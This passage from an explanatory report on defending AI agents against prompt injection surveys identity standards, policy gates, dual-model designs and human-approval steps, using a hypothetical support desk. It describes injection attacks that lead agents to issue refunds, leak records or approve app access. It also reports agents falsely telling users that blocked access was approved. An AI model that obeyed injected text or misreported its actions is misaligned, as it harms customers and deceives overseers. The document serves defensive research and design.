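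The copied access lists can go out of date. If a manager removes someone from a project in the morning and the index updates overnight, that person can still query the project's documents for the rest of the day. The search software can prevent this by checking each passage against the current permissions in the original system before returning it, but this makes each search somewhat slower.

Checking the employee's permissions would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot searches only what she can open, and the attacker was after those files. Limiting the search to what the task needs would have left less to steal. Answering a question about travel expenses requires the expenses policy and perhaps her recent receipts, but not her whole mailbox.

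Booth and colleagues also ask whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. An employee may have access to a list of offices due to close and a list of who works where, but the company may not want anyone to combine them before it announces layoffs. An access list on each file can't prevent that. An agent that posts its answer in a group chat should use only documents that everyone in the chat may read, which could leave it with very few. The concept paper doesn't propose a solution for combined answers, and NIST's planned project excludes retrieval-augmented generation (answering questions from retrieved documents).

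### Progress on standards

NIST published the concept paper in February 2026 to ask how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It proposes a project to build working examples with commercial products and publish a practical guide. The project would start with agents inside companies and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. NIST also asks which controls can limit the damage after a prompt injection.

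The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and *Back to the Future*, which draws on them. The guide has not appeared yet. In mid-November, the project's page at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments.

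So far, NIST holds that companies should treat agents as entities with their own identifiers and credentials, and that existing standards cover much of what they need. It considers consumer agents a harder case. If a customer gives an agent her password for a shopping site, the site may not be able to tell the agent from the customer.

Industry broadly supports giving agents their own identities and limited credentials. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarizes responses to a separate NIST request about agent security. Respondents generally agreed that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Okta, Cloudflare and others called for unique identities, scoped permissions and revocation at machine speed. Several of these companies sell identity products, so they have a reason to favor this approach.

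The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a leading standard for connecting models to tools, has the most detailed rules already in use. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), revised on July 28, when a program calls a protected tool server without a token, the server rejects the call and returns directions for getting one. The server should also list the scopes the call needs. The program must name the server when it requests the token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the server to reject tokens issued for any other service and forbids it from passing on the token it receives. To call another system, the server must get a separate token.

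These rules have large gaps. Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server can accept requests from anyone and still comply with the protocol. The rules also cover only servers reached over the web. A tool server running on the user's machine normally takes its credentials from its local environment, which may well contain the long-lived keys that NIST warns about.

MCP's method for adding permissions can also work against least privilege. When a job needs a new scope, the program should request it together with all the scopes it requested before, so that it doesn't lose any. Over a long job, the agent may accumulate every permission that any step required. An injection near the end could then use far more permissions than one at the start. The company could avoid this by using a new token for each stage, but it would have to ask the user for consent more often.

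A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can become a confused deputy even when no model is fooled. MCP's *Security Best Practices* describes a proxy server that connects many programs to an outside service under a single identity. A user approves the proxy once, and her browser stores a cookie recording that consent. An attacker then registers a malicious program with the proxy and gets her to open a link. The outside service recognizes the proxy and the cookie and skips the consent page, so the attacker's program obtains access she never approved. MCP therefore requires such proxies to ask for consent separately for each program that registers this way.

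Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements in the July revision and says that none introduces a fundamentally new concept. One requires programs to check which authorization server sent a response, when the response includes that information, so that they don't mistake one server's credentials for another's.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, is also working on agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and is continuing it under another name. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a narrower problem, which is that different systems record agents differently in tokens. It proposes separate fields for the registered program,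 the person who gave permission and the agent using that permission. This is one person's proposal, and the IETF has not endorsed it.

In May, the IETF (2026) circulated a draft charter that expands the OAuth working group's scope to cover delegation to automated agents, including agents that work across several organizations. The draft sets December 2026 as the target for submitting two specifications, OAuth 2.1 and Transaction Tokens, for final review. MCP's rules already rely on OAuth 2.1, and NIST says Transaction Tokens could help ensure that permissions shrink as one agent delegates to another.

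The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth, considers existing frameworks adequate for agents that work within a single organization. In *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI*, the foundation identifies delegation across networks of connected agents as the harder problem, and it is developing an extension for one party to act on another's behalf. The support desk runs its own agent, records and refunds, so it can use token exchange without waiting for this work.

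### What a valid token proves

The refund system can use a valid token to verify that the support agent is calling on behalf of employee 118 and that the authorization server permitted this kind of request. The token does not show whose instructions the agent is following.

When the agent follows the malicious note and requests another customer's record, the record system denies the request. But the $60 refund in the note is small enough to fall within the limits for the employee, the agent and the task, so the refund system pays it. The log shows a routine refund, made by the correct agent for an employee authorized to issue it.

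South and colleagues argue that resource permissions constrain a model even when someone has tricked it. The permissions block access to anything outside them, but an attacker can still use everything they allow, so a token with narrower permissions leaves the attacker with less. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol as tying a user's signed authorization to the contents of a transaction. An injection can't change the recipient after the user signs, though it may influence what the agent asks the user to sign.

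A hijacked agent may also get around the limits on its token by obtaining other credentials. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent can gain more access by finding forgotten keys. It also notes that an agent could ask the user for her password by misusing an MCP feature meant for asking users questions. If she provides it, the agent has her full login, and the limits on its own credential no longer matter. Under the protocol, developers should not use the feature for sensitive information, but a user who sees a plausible request may not know that.

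The ticket number in the token at least helps an investigator who notices a suspicious refund find the text that caused it. Booth and colleagues are interested in also tracking where an agent's input came from and using that to decide what the agent may do. The refund system could then apply a lower limit when the agent has just read a stranger's ticket than when it is following an employee's typed request, even though the agent and the employee are the same in both cases.

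## Checking each action against rules outside the model

A token sets the same limits on every call that uses it. A policy gate can be more selective because it checks each tool call and its arguments and can compare them with facts about the task. The company can put the gate between the agent and its tools or inside the system that receives the call.

### How a policy gate decides

The gate repeats the same steps for every call:

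1. It receives the name of the tool and the arguments that the model has written.
2. It looks up which person the agent is acting for and which task it is working on.
3. It finds the rules for that tool and tests their conditions against the arguments.
4. It allows the call, refuses it, or holds it for human approval. If no rule applies, it refuses.

As with the fields in a token, the identity and the task must come from the company's own software, never from the model.

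Suppose the support company writes three rules:

1. Allow the agent to read a record if it belongs to the customer who filed the ticket.
2. Allow a refund if the order belongs to that customer and the amount is no more than $100.
3. Allow an email to the address on that customer's account, and hold an email to any other address.

A customer may have a good reason to want a receipt sent to an accountant, so the third rule holds some emails instead of refusing them. Suppose the hostile ticket arrives from customer C-2207, whose last order cost $60, and the model follows the note.

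| Tool call | What the gate finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $60 to C-2207 | The order belongs to C-2207 and the amount is under $100 | Allowed |
| Read another customer's record | No rule allows it | Refused |
| Email the address given in the ticket | The address isn't on C-2207's account | Held for approval |

The attacker gets the $60 but not the other customer's record. Even if an employee carelessly approves the email, it can't contain that record, because the model never received it. The agent also can't change who may use an account, because no rule mentions the tool for doing that. Since the system refuses actions by default, any tool a developer adds later stays off until someone writes a rule for it.

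When the gate refuses a call, it returns an error so the model can carry on with the rest of the task. A hijacked model may try again, so the gate has to check every retry.

### Fooled models and blocked actions

A permission check doesn't make the model harder to fool. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measured separately how often injected text fooled a model and how often harm followed. Hagverdiyev tested five small open models in 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. After a model read the injected text, Hagverdiyev saved its next request and sent that same request to services with different permission checks. Because the request didn't change, any difference in the outcome came from the checks.

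The models made 2,054 requests that went beyond the user's task. With a broad credential, the service carried out 1,649 of them, and the rest failed for other reasons. When the service checked each request's action and resource against the task, it carried out none of them and did not refuse any request that the task permitted. Binding the token to a secret key made no further difference, as expected, since nobody had stolen the token. Using a separate policy program raised the typical response time from about 2 milliseconds to between 14 and 24 milliseconds, a small delay compared with the time a model takes to write a request.

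Hagverdiyev acknowledges that a correctly enforced check should produce zero. The researcher supplied the right permissions for each scenario in advance, which is the hard part in practice. In the earlier formula, the check reduced *D* but did not change *p*.

Developers often try to get the same protection by writing the rule into the model's instructions instead of checking it outside the model. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) compared the two approaches using agents that operate a browser in which the user is already signed in. Before a service lets another company's app into an account, it usually asks the account holder to click an approval button, which an agent in the user's browser can also click.

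In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page. An attacker had added a short note to the page that presented approving an app's access as a routine step. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete the setup tasks listed in a guide, and the attacker's note supplied a web address where the service would send the account's billing events. Hossen used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorized action in all 73 runs. When a harmless note replaced the attacker's, they attempted it in none of 92 runs.

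Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorize access. It still approved the app in 7 of 10 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. With the same instruction, only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded on another version of the pages, which labelled the injected note as untrusted and used standard consent wording. A developer who tested only on the labelled pages would have thought the instruction worked well.

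Hossen's alternative is the authority envelope gate. Before the agent starts, the service receives an envelope, which lists exactly what the user's task authorizes, such as one named app for one named account. The service rejects any approval or registration outside the envelope. A request for a summary authorizes nothing, so its envelope is empty.

With the gate, the agents tried the unauthorized action in all 70 runs, sending 103 requests in total, and the service rejected every one. In 73 control runs, the user's task named the action, and the gate allowed it every time. Hossen also tested a near miss, in which the user named one account and the page contained a request for access to another with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong account in all five runs, and the gate rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight of its runs and sent nothing.

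The 0 of 70 result follows from the design, because the envelope was empty and the agent had no other way to take the action. The control runs and the near miss are more informative, since a gate that rejected everything would also score 0 of 70. Hossen ran the service, so it could receive the envelope directly. The operator of an outside service would need to know that an agent was controlling the session and have a trustworthy way to receive the user's envelope. The support company owns its refund system and could arrange both.

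### Rules that change during a task

An envelope stays fixed, but the requirements of some tasks become clear only during the work. For example, a user might ask an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Nobody can tell which tools the agent will need until it has read the email, and by then an attacker's text may also have reached the model.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a gate for such tasks. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. Two rules for the support agent might look like this in simplified form:

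```
forbid issue_refund when amount > 100, fallback: ask the user
allow  issue_refund when customer == "C-2207"
```

Progent checks the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. When a "forbid" rule blocks a call, the fallback can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error that explains the problem to the model.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything else. As the agent works, the model can propose changes. Ordinary software then compares the new rules, *P′*, with the current ones, *P*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of all calls that *P* allows, the software applies the change automatically only when

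*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

meaning that the new rules allow nothing that the old ones refused. To test this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a logical formula. The solver looks for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would refuse. If one exists, the change needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions.

In the example, one item on Alice's list is to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack, which requires approval. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name, and the software accepts the restriction automatically. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the injection fools the model that writes the rules, permission to send email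 would expand the agent's access, so somebody would have to approve it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks achieved their goal, and with it only 1.0% did. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), Progent cut the attackers' success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

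To simulate a careless user, the main experiments approved every expansion automatically, so the solver stopped nothing and these results don't test its protection. The low attack success shows that the rule-writing model usually produced good rules and that injections seldom corrupted them. The first set of rules, with no later changes, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Shi and colleagues also ran a version with human review and got 0%, but they assumed a security-conscious reviewer who rejects dangerous permissions.

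They report that Progent had little effect on the agent's ability to complete its tasks. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, found much the same on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o: the agent completed 76% of tasks with Progent and 79% without it. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 64% and 73%. They found a far larger drop on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, where completion with GPT-4o fell from 53% to 7%. Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing defence, but AgentDyn's creators also report a sharp drop.

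Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built *AgentDyn* because they thought existing benchmarks made defences look too good. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. All 60 of AgentDyn's tasks do, and each includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. AgentDyn's tasks also offer more tools, about 33 on average compared with 20 in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues blame Progent's drop on the difficulty of setting accurate rules for so many tools.

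### Rules about where information came from

A check based only on the tool and its arguments can't distinguish a refund that an employee requested from one that a stranger's ticket prompted. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a form of mandatory access control, in which a central policy determines which actions are allowed and individual programs can't override it.

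Their system, SEAgent, labels every tool, agent and document database. A tool's labels cover what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, whether its output is trustworthy and whether that output is private. As the agent works, SEAgent records each tool call and message in a graph of how information has moved. A rule describes a path through this graph. One of the rules they tested says, in effect:

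```
deny
path: tool A -> anything -> tool B
when: A returns unfiltered text from outside, and
      B writes or executes, with moderate or high sensitivity
```

The "anything" in the middle lets a rule follow information through several agents. In one example, a user has installed a malicious search agent that has no access to the front door lock, so it asks a trusted agent to unlock the door. SEAgent has labelled the search agent untrusted, finds the path from that agent to the lock, and blocks the call. SEAgent can refuse a request because of an agent earlier in the chain, which a system that receives a delegated token can't do.

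SEAgent clears the agent's working context and the graph after each request. Otherwise, a web search in the morning could block an unrelated action in the afternoon. When the agent needs text from an earlier request, SEAgent restores it together with the record of its source.

SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.1% to 0%. The rate was also 0% on an extended version of another benchmark, InjecAgent, where attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded between 7% and 80% of the time, depending on the type of attack. Ji and colleagues measured ordinary work on a different benchmark, API-Bank, where the share of correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3%. They therefore don't report how much useful work the agent could still do on the tasks used in the security tests.

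That matters because the rule above is very broad. On the support desk, every ticket is unfiltered text from outside and every refund is a sensitive write, so the rule would block all refunds. The company could change "deny" to "ask", which SEAgent also supports, but an employee would then have to approve each refund.

In a variant of the API-Bank test, SEAgent wrongly blocked two harmless tasks in which the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to save health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that a real deployment could avoid this by labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but that label would also let an attacker's text through, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

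Unlike Progent, SEAgent allows any call that no rule covers. This default makes it easier to install, but calls to a mislabeled tool may match no rule and therefore be allowed.

| Design | Test | Attack success, without and with the gate | Tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9%, 1.0% | 79%, 76% (measured by Wang and colleagues) |
| Progent | AgentDyn | 39%, 2% | 53%, 7% (measured by Wang and colleagues) |
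| SEAgent | AgentDojo | 39.1%, 0% | Not measured on this benchmark |
| SEAgent | API-Bank | No attacks in this test | 73.0%, 68.3% (correct tool calls) |
| Authority envelope gate | Two browser scenarios | 73 of 73, 0 of 70 | 73 of 73 authorized actions with the gate |

The percentages come from different experiments, so small differences between designs mean little. Several come from experiments with GPT-4o, now an old model. These attacks may succeed less often against current models, which may also write better rules.

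### Dropping privileges after reading a stranger's text

SEAgent's path rule is a rough version of the rule that David C passed on, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This adds one more set to the intersection rule for each outside author whose text the agent reads:

effective permissions = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T* ∩ *W*₁ ∩ *W*₂ ∩ …

Here *W*₁ is what the first author may do, *W*₂ what the second may do, and so on. The note's $60 refund now fails, because customers can't issue themselves refunds. If the agent then reads a second customer's ticket, it can't open either customer's record, because neither customer may see the other's.

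The agent's privileges have to stay reduced as long as the text, or anything derived from it, remains in the model's input. This includes a summary of the ticket, since the note may have influenced it. The agent can regain its privileges only by starting again without that material.

This rule would stop most useful work if it were applied to a single model. Designers avoid this by splitting the agent into two models. One reads untrusted text but can't act, and the other can act but doesn't read that text. The second model still needs some information from the first, and the designs differ mainly in how much they allow it to receive.

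CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, allows tool calls to use values that the planning model never sees. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how CaMeL works. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program specifying which tools to call and in what order. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from the untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fills in the extracted values. It also labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the arguments and their labels to policy functions that allow or deny the call.

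On the support desk, an employee might ask the agent to refund a late order described in a ticket. The planner's program would read the ticket, have the second model extract the order number, look up the order and issue the refund. The note in the ticket can't add a step that emails another customer's record, because the planner writes the program before the second model reads the note. However, the note can still change the order number that the second model extracts.

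Ji and colleagues used that weakness in an attack on CaMeL. A homeowner asks the agent to give his daughter access to the front door and says her ID is in a recent message. An attacker adds text to the message that substitutes another ID. CaMeL follows the correct plan but gives the attacker access. A policy that rejected all values from messages would have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked the homeowner's request. A better policy might require the ID to belong to an account he has already registered as his daughter's.

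*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. The Explore Agent has access to all the untrusted text but cannot act, while the Safe Agent has the tools. At each step, the Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent a short hint, limited to 100 or 200 characters in the paper's tests. The Explore Agent has access to the Safe Agent's actions so far, so it can limit each hint to what the next step needs. A detector screens every hint for injections.

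Hu and colleagues base the limit on their observation that attacks on the newest models tend to need long passages of persuasive text. Unlike CaMeL, Twin Agent doesn't have to plan everything in advance, and it can adjust its plan in response to new information.

Hu and colleagues compared both designs on AgentDojo, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| | No defence | CaMeL | Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
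| Tasks completed | 61.9% | 30.9% | 62.9% |
| Attack success | 41.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

CaMeL was at a slight disadvantage here because Hu and colleagues allowed its planner three attempts instead of the usual ten to reduce computing costs. They give the originally reported completion rate as about 35%. CaMeL did better in tests by Wang and colleagues, where GPT-4o completed 53% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 79% without a defense. But with CaMeL it completed none of the AgentDyn tasks, and it took about nine times as long on AgentDojo as it did undefended.

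*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's drop in performance on AgentDojo "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. This is plausible for tasks that failed because the planner wrote a bad program. But better planning won't help when the right next step depends on information found only in the untrusted text, as it does in every AgentDyn task.

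Twin Agent's average also conceals a cost. Completion on the Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, while travel, banking and office tasks improved.

Hu and colleagues also tested Twin Agent on real software bugs, with injections hidden in the bug reports. The undefended agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.2, followed 97% of the injections, while Twin Agent followed none. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, about the same as the undefended agent, at roughly twice the cost. Without the hints passed between its two models, it fixed none.

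Hu and colleagues then designed an attack specifically for Twin Agent. They used another model to optimize short malicious hints and put an instruction in the bug report for the Explore Agent to copy one word for word. In a separate test of this step, the agent copied the hints every time. In the full attack, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of those, or 4.7% of all tasks. The attack never succeeded when they ran those 11 tasks five more times each, so luck seems to have played a large part. But an attacker can get more chances by submitting more reports. If attempts are independent and each has a 4.7% chance of success, fifteen attempts give about an even chance that at least one succeeds.

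In CaMeL, the attacker's text can't change the sequence of steps, however persuasive it is. Twin Agent instead relies on short messages being unpersuasive, and Hu and colleagues say it offers no formal guarantee. Neither design ensures that the values in a call are correct. A hundred characters can hold an attacker's account number or email address, so a company using either design would still want a gate that checks the values.

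### Writing the rules

Security staff can write rules that apply to every task, such as a ban on changing permissions. Progent checks these before the rules for the current task, so no task can permit what a general rule forbids. Hand-written rules can be very effective when the people writing them know the tools well. On ASB, they reduced the success rate of attacks against Progent to 0%, compared with 3.9% for rules written by a model.

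The rules are also easy to get wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. The gate will allow mail to anyone if someone forgets to restrict the recipient, and it will block ordinary work if someone sets a limit too low. The company can catch some of these mistakes by running new rules on old tickets before enforcing them. The agent should not be able to edit the rules.

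Staff can't write separate rules for every employee request, so Progent has a model write them. SEAgent requires less rule-writing because its rules refer to labels, so a new tool only needs to be labeled. Ji and colleagues had a model propose the labels and a person check them.

Rules for a single task are only as precise as the request they come from. Hossen's gate built its envelope by matching the user's words to two fixed patterns. The request, to complete whatever setup tasks a guide listed, named no web address, so the envelope was empty. The gate would have refused that registration even if the address in the guide had been legitimate. To allow it, the user would have had to repeat the request with the address included.

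How often this happens depends on how people phrase their requests. Hagverdiyev cites results for PAuth, which also derives permissions from the user's request. PAuth authorized 71 of 100 tasks as originally worded without asking the user anything, and all 100 after the researchers made the wording more specific.

Other designs try to handle vague requests without asking the user to rephrase them. Progent lets the agent seek approval for extra permissions when it discovers that it needs them. AuthGraph, proposed by Wang and colleagues, has a planning model mark the steps where the agent might have to adapt and list the tools it is allowed to use there. With GPT-4o, AuthGraph completed 51% of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 53% without a defence, and 2% of attacks succeeded. But Wang and colleagues exclude cases where the user tells the agent to do whatever an email says, because the user has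 chosen to trust the email.

A support desk routinely gives its agent that kind of instruction. "Deal with this ticket" doesn't specify which actions are acceptable, and the details can come only from the stranger who wrote the ticket. The company can't derive useful limits from such a request, so it has to decide in advance which actions any ticket may lead to, as in the three rules at the start of this section.

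### Harm within the rules

The $60 refund passes those three rules because the company allows small refunds to customers who file tickets. The company could also require the delivery firm's tracking data to show that the parcel was late. The gate would then refuse the refund if the parcel arrived on time, regardless of any claim in the note about the billing team. An attacker whose parcel was late would still get the refund, but an honest customer could have got it too.

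A model can also do harm by repeating permitted actions. A rule that only limits each refund to $100 will allow the same refund repeatedly. In an early trial, Hagverdiyev saw a model make a legitimate payment twice, and a check of the action and resource couldn't detect the duplicate. To prevent this, the gate needs a record of past actions and a rule such as "total refunds may not exceed the price of the order".

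A refund can also go to the wrong customer. Suppose an employee asks the agent to refund $60 to each customer who was charged twice during an outage. The agent finds the affected customers in the billing system, but it also reads recent tickets, and one of them contains a false claim that customer C-2207 is owed a refund too. The task doesn't come from a single ticket, so the gate can't check that the refund is going to the customer who filed the ticket. The tool is correct, the amount is within the limit and C-2207 is a real customer.

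AuthGraph is designed to address this problem by having a planner specify where each important argument must come from before the agent reads any outside text. In Wang and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel, and a malicious hotel listing supplies a fake flight code. AuthGraph requires the code to come from the flight search, so it blocks the booking. On the support desk, the equivalent rule would accept customer numbers only from the billing system. When Wang and colleagues removed this check, attack success on AgentDojo rose from 1% to 18%. The check isn't fully deterministic, because AuthGraph uses a language model when a simple text match fails. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who has altered the billing system's own data.

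Some harmful choices break no rule that a company could reasonably write. For example, an injection might cause an agent to book one legitimate hotel instead of another. Shi and colleagues left two such attacks out of their AgentDojo tests because Progent isn't meant to stop them.

Finally, a gate on tool calls doesn't check what the agent tells the user. In Hossen's experiment, the gate blocked the app's access in all 53 runs of the approval scenario. In 49 of them, the agent's final answer still listed approving the access as a next step for the user, and in two others it falsely reported that the access had been approved. A user who follows that advice approves the access with her own authority, which gives the attacker what the gate had blocked. Hossen recommends that the software show users the service's decision directly and treat the agent's summary as if it contained text from the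 page.

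## How a human approval step works

A support agent sometimes needs to do something that no rule can safely allow in advance. For example, a customer's $480 coffee machine arrives broken, but the company's gate lets the agent refund only up to $100. The gate can hold the agent's refund call until an employee reviews and approves it. If the gate refused every larger refund, these customers would have to start again with a human employee.

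### Which actions to hold

If every action needed approval, an employee would end up doing the agent's job, so the company needs criteria for which actions to review. Four criteria cover most cases: whether the action can be undone, how much it could cost, whether it sends data outside the company, and whether it changes who has access to what.

| Criterion | Hold | Allow |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Deleting a customer's account | Adding a note to a ticket |
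| Size of the loss | A refund above $100 | A refund of $100 or less |
| Data leaving the company | An email to an address that isn't on the account | An email to the address on the account |
| Access | Letting another person use the account | Viewing the list of people who may use it |

Meeting one criterion can be enough to require human approval. Sending an email is free, for example, but nobody can take it back once a stranger has read it. Whether an action can be reversed also depends on who benefits from it. The company can probably recover a mistaken refund from an honest customer, but not from an attacker who has already emptied the account.

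An attacker can stay under a $100 limit on each refund by asking for $95 at a time, so the approval step should add up each customer's refunds and hold any that takes the total past $100 until a person approves it.

In their guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to block high-impact actions until a person approves them. Their examples are system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. A request to delete logs should also wait for a person's approval.

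The agencies say that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A note that convinces the agent that a refund is routine could also convince it that nobody needs to check it. The agencies do want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, so an agent may ask for more approvals than the rules require, but not fewer.

The guidance suggests approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and adds a person for high stakes. Approval by agents alone is the weakest part of this advice. Separation of duties means that whoever proposes a sensitive action may not also approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) quotes an industry analyst's warning that agents can get around this rule "by routing through each other". Even without collusion, a second agent that reads the same ticket as the first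 may be misled by the same note.

The agencies also connect approval to privilege. They recommend least privilege and, for anything high-impact, a just-in-time credential, which the system issues at the moment of use. The agent should prove its identity again before every privileged call, and it should never be able to change its own privileges.

The support desk agent should have no credential that can pay $480. A small separate program can hold that credential and use it only when it receives a valid approval. *Guarded Commits* (2026) explains why with the example of a coding agent that merges its changes into a company's software. If the agent holds the credential for merging, it can call the merge function directly and skip the approval.

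### Holding the call and showing it

When the agent requests the $480 refund, the gate stores the call and returns a pending-approval status to the model. Nothing reaches the refund system yet, so even a fully compromised model can't move the money. The agent can continue with the rest of the ticket in the meantime.

The gate also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. Jing's system refuses a request if nobody answers it within a fixed time. If it approved unanswered requests instead, an attacker could submit a ticket at three in the morning and wait for the time to run out.

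Next, the gate shows the request to an employee. It should build the screen from the stored call and the company's own records, because an attacker who controls the agent also controls how the agent describes its actions. The agent might write "refund for a broken coffee machine, already verified by billing" while the call pays someone else. A better screen would look something like this:

```
Refund:    $480.00
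Order:     O-9315, coffee machine
Customer:  C-2207
Pay to:    card ending 4417 (NOT the card used for this order)
Source:    support-agent, while handling ticket T-4812
Earlier refunds to this customer in the past 30 days: $60.00
```

The fourth line matters most if the ticket is malicious, because an employee who saw only the agent's summary would have no reason to ask about the card.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes four principles for approval screens. The screen should repeat the user's original restriction word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. It should show the actual tool, item and recipient. It should describe the combined effect of the pending action and the relevant earlier steps in one statement. And it should link each claim to the events behind it and mark any missing evidence.

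An employee can easily overlook the combined effect of an agent's steps, because each step may look harmless on its own. Suppose the agent has read customer C-2207's record and is about to email a delivery firm. If the approval screen shows only the email's recipient and subject, the employee has to work out what information the agent has. A more useful screen would show that the email contains the customer's home address and order history, and that the user asked the agent not to share personal details.

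The company must also decide whether to show the agent's own explanation. The explanation can help when the agent has a good reason that isn't in the records, but it also gives an attacker a way to address the employee. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested language models as approvers and found that the agent's text could sway them. Showing a card built from the action's real effect largely removed this influence, even when the agent's text was still displayed. The result may not apply to people, who can read the same screen far less carefully when busy.

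### Getting consent from the right person

The employee has to answer on a channel that the agent can't operate. The browser agents in Hossen's experiment pressed the approval button themselves, and instructions on the page to review the request first made no difference. Typing "yes" in a chat window is no safer if the agent can post there too.

The company could send the request to an app on the employee's phone and have her confirm with a passkey, a cryptographic key that she unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), the approver's passkey signs a record that includes the specific action. A hijacked agent or a thief who has only her password can't produce that signature because they don't have the key.

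In the same design, the approver signs a "mandate" in advance. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval each time, and an expiry date. Each request the agent then makes is marked to show whether the action falls within the mandate or a person approved it specifically. The refund system can then accept a $60 refund on the mandate alone but require a fresh signature for a $480 refund.

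A signature proves that the employee's key was used to approve the action, but not that she understood it. A passkey prompt usually shows the service's name but not the transaction details, so she still depends on the screen that describes the refund. The gate also has to check her permissions. If she may refund only $200 herself, her approval shouldn't release a $480 refund.

### Tying consent to one refund

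Approval binding means tying an approval to the exact action shown, so that it authorizes nothing else. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data. If anyone changes a single digit of the refund, the hash changes completely. Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes a signed receipt, which for the coffee machine might look like this:

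```json
{
  "approver": "employee-118",
  "action_hash": "9c41e7...",
  "policy": "refunds-v12",
  "nonce": "7f3a91",
  "valid": "10:05 to 10:20"
}
```

Schrock's proposal is a draft from a company, EMILIA Protocol, and not an established standard, but it collects the usual ingredients in one place. Before the refund system pays, it computes the hash of the call it has received and compares it with the hash in the receipt:

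*H*(call received) = *H*(call approved)

If a hijacked agent gets approval for a $480 refund and then submits a call for $1,900, or for another customer, the call's hash won't match the approved one and the system rejects the call. The software has to write every call in one standard form before it computes the hash. Otherwise "480" and "480.00" would give different hashes, and the system would reject a valid refund.

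*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports 17 security advisories in which three agent products let an approval cover something it shouldn't have. All have since been fixed.

The nonce is a number that works only once. Without it, the agent could submit the same approved call five times, and each copy would have the correct hash, so the company would pay $2,400. The refund system has to mark the nonce as used in the same step that accepts the call. Otherwise, two copies that arrive together might both pass.

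The validity period stops the agent from saving an approval for later. The employee approved the refund at 10:05 because the machine was broken and the customer had no replacement. By next week the company may have sent a replacement, so the reason for the refund may no longer apply.

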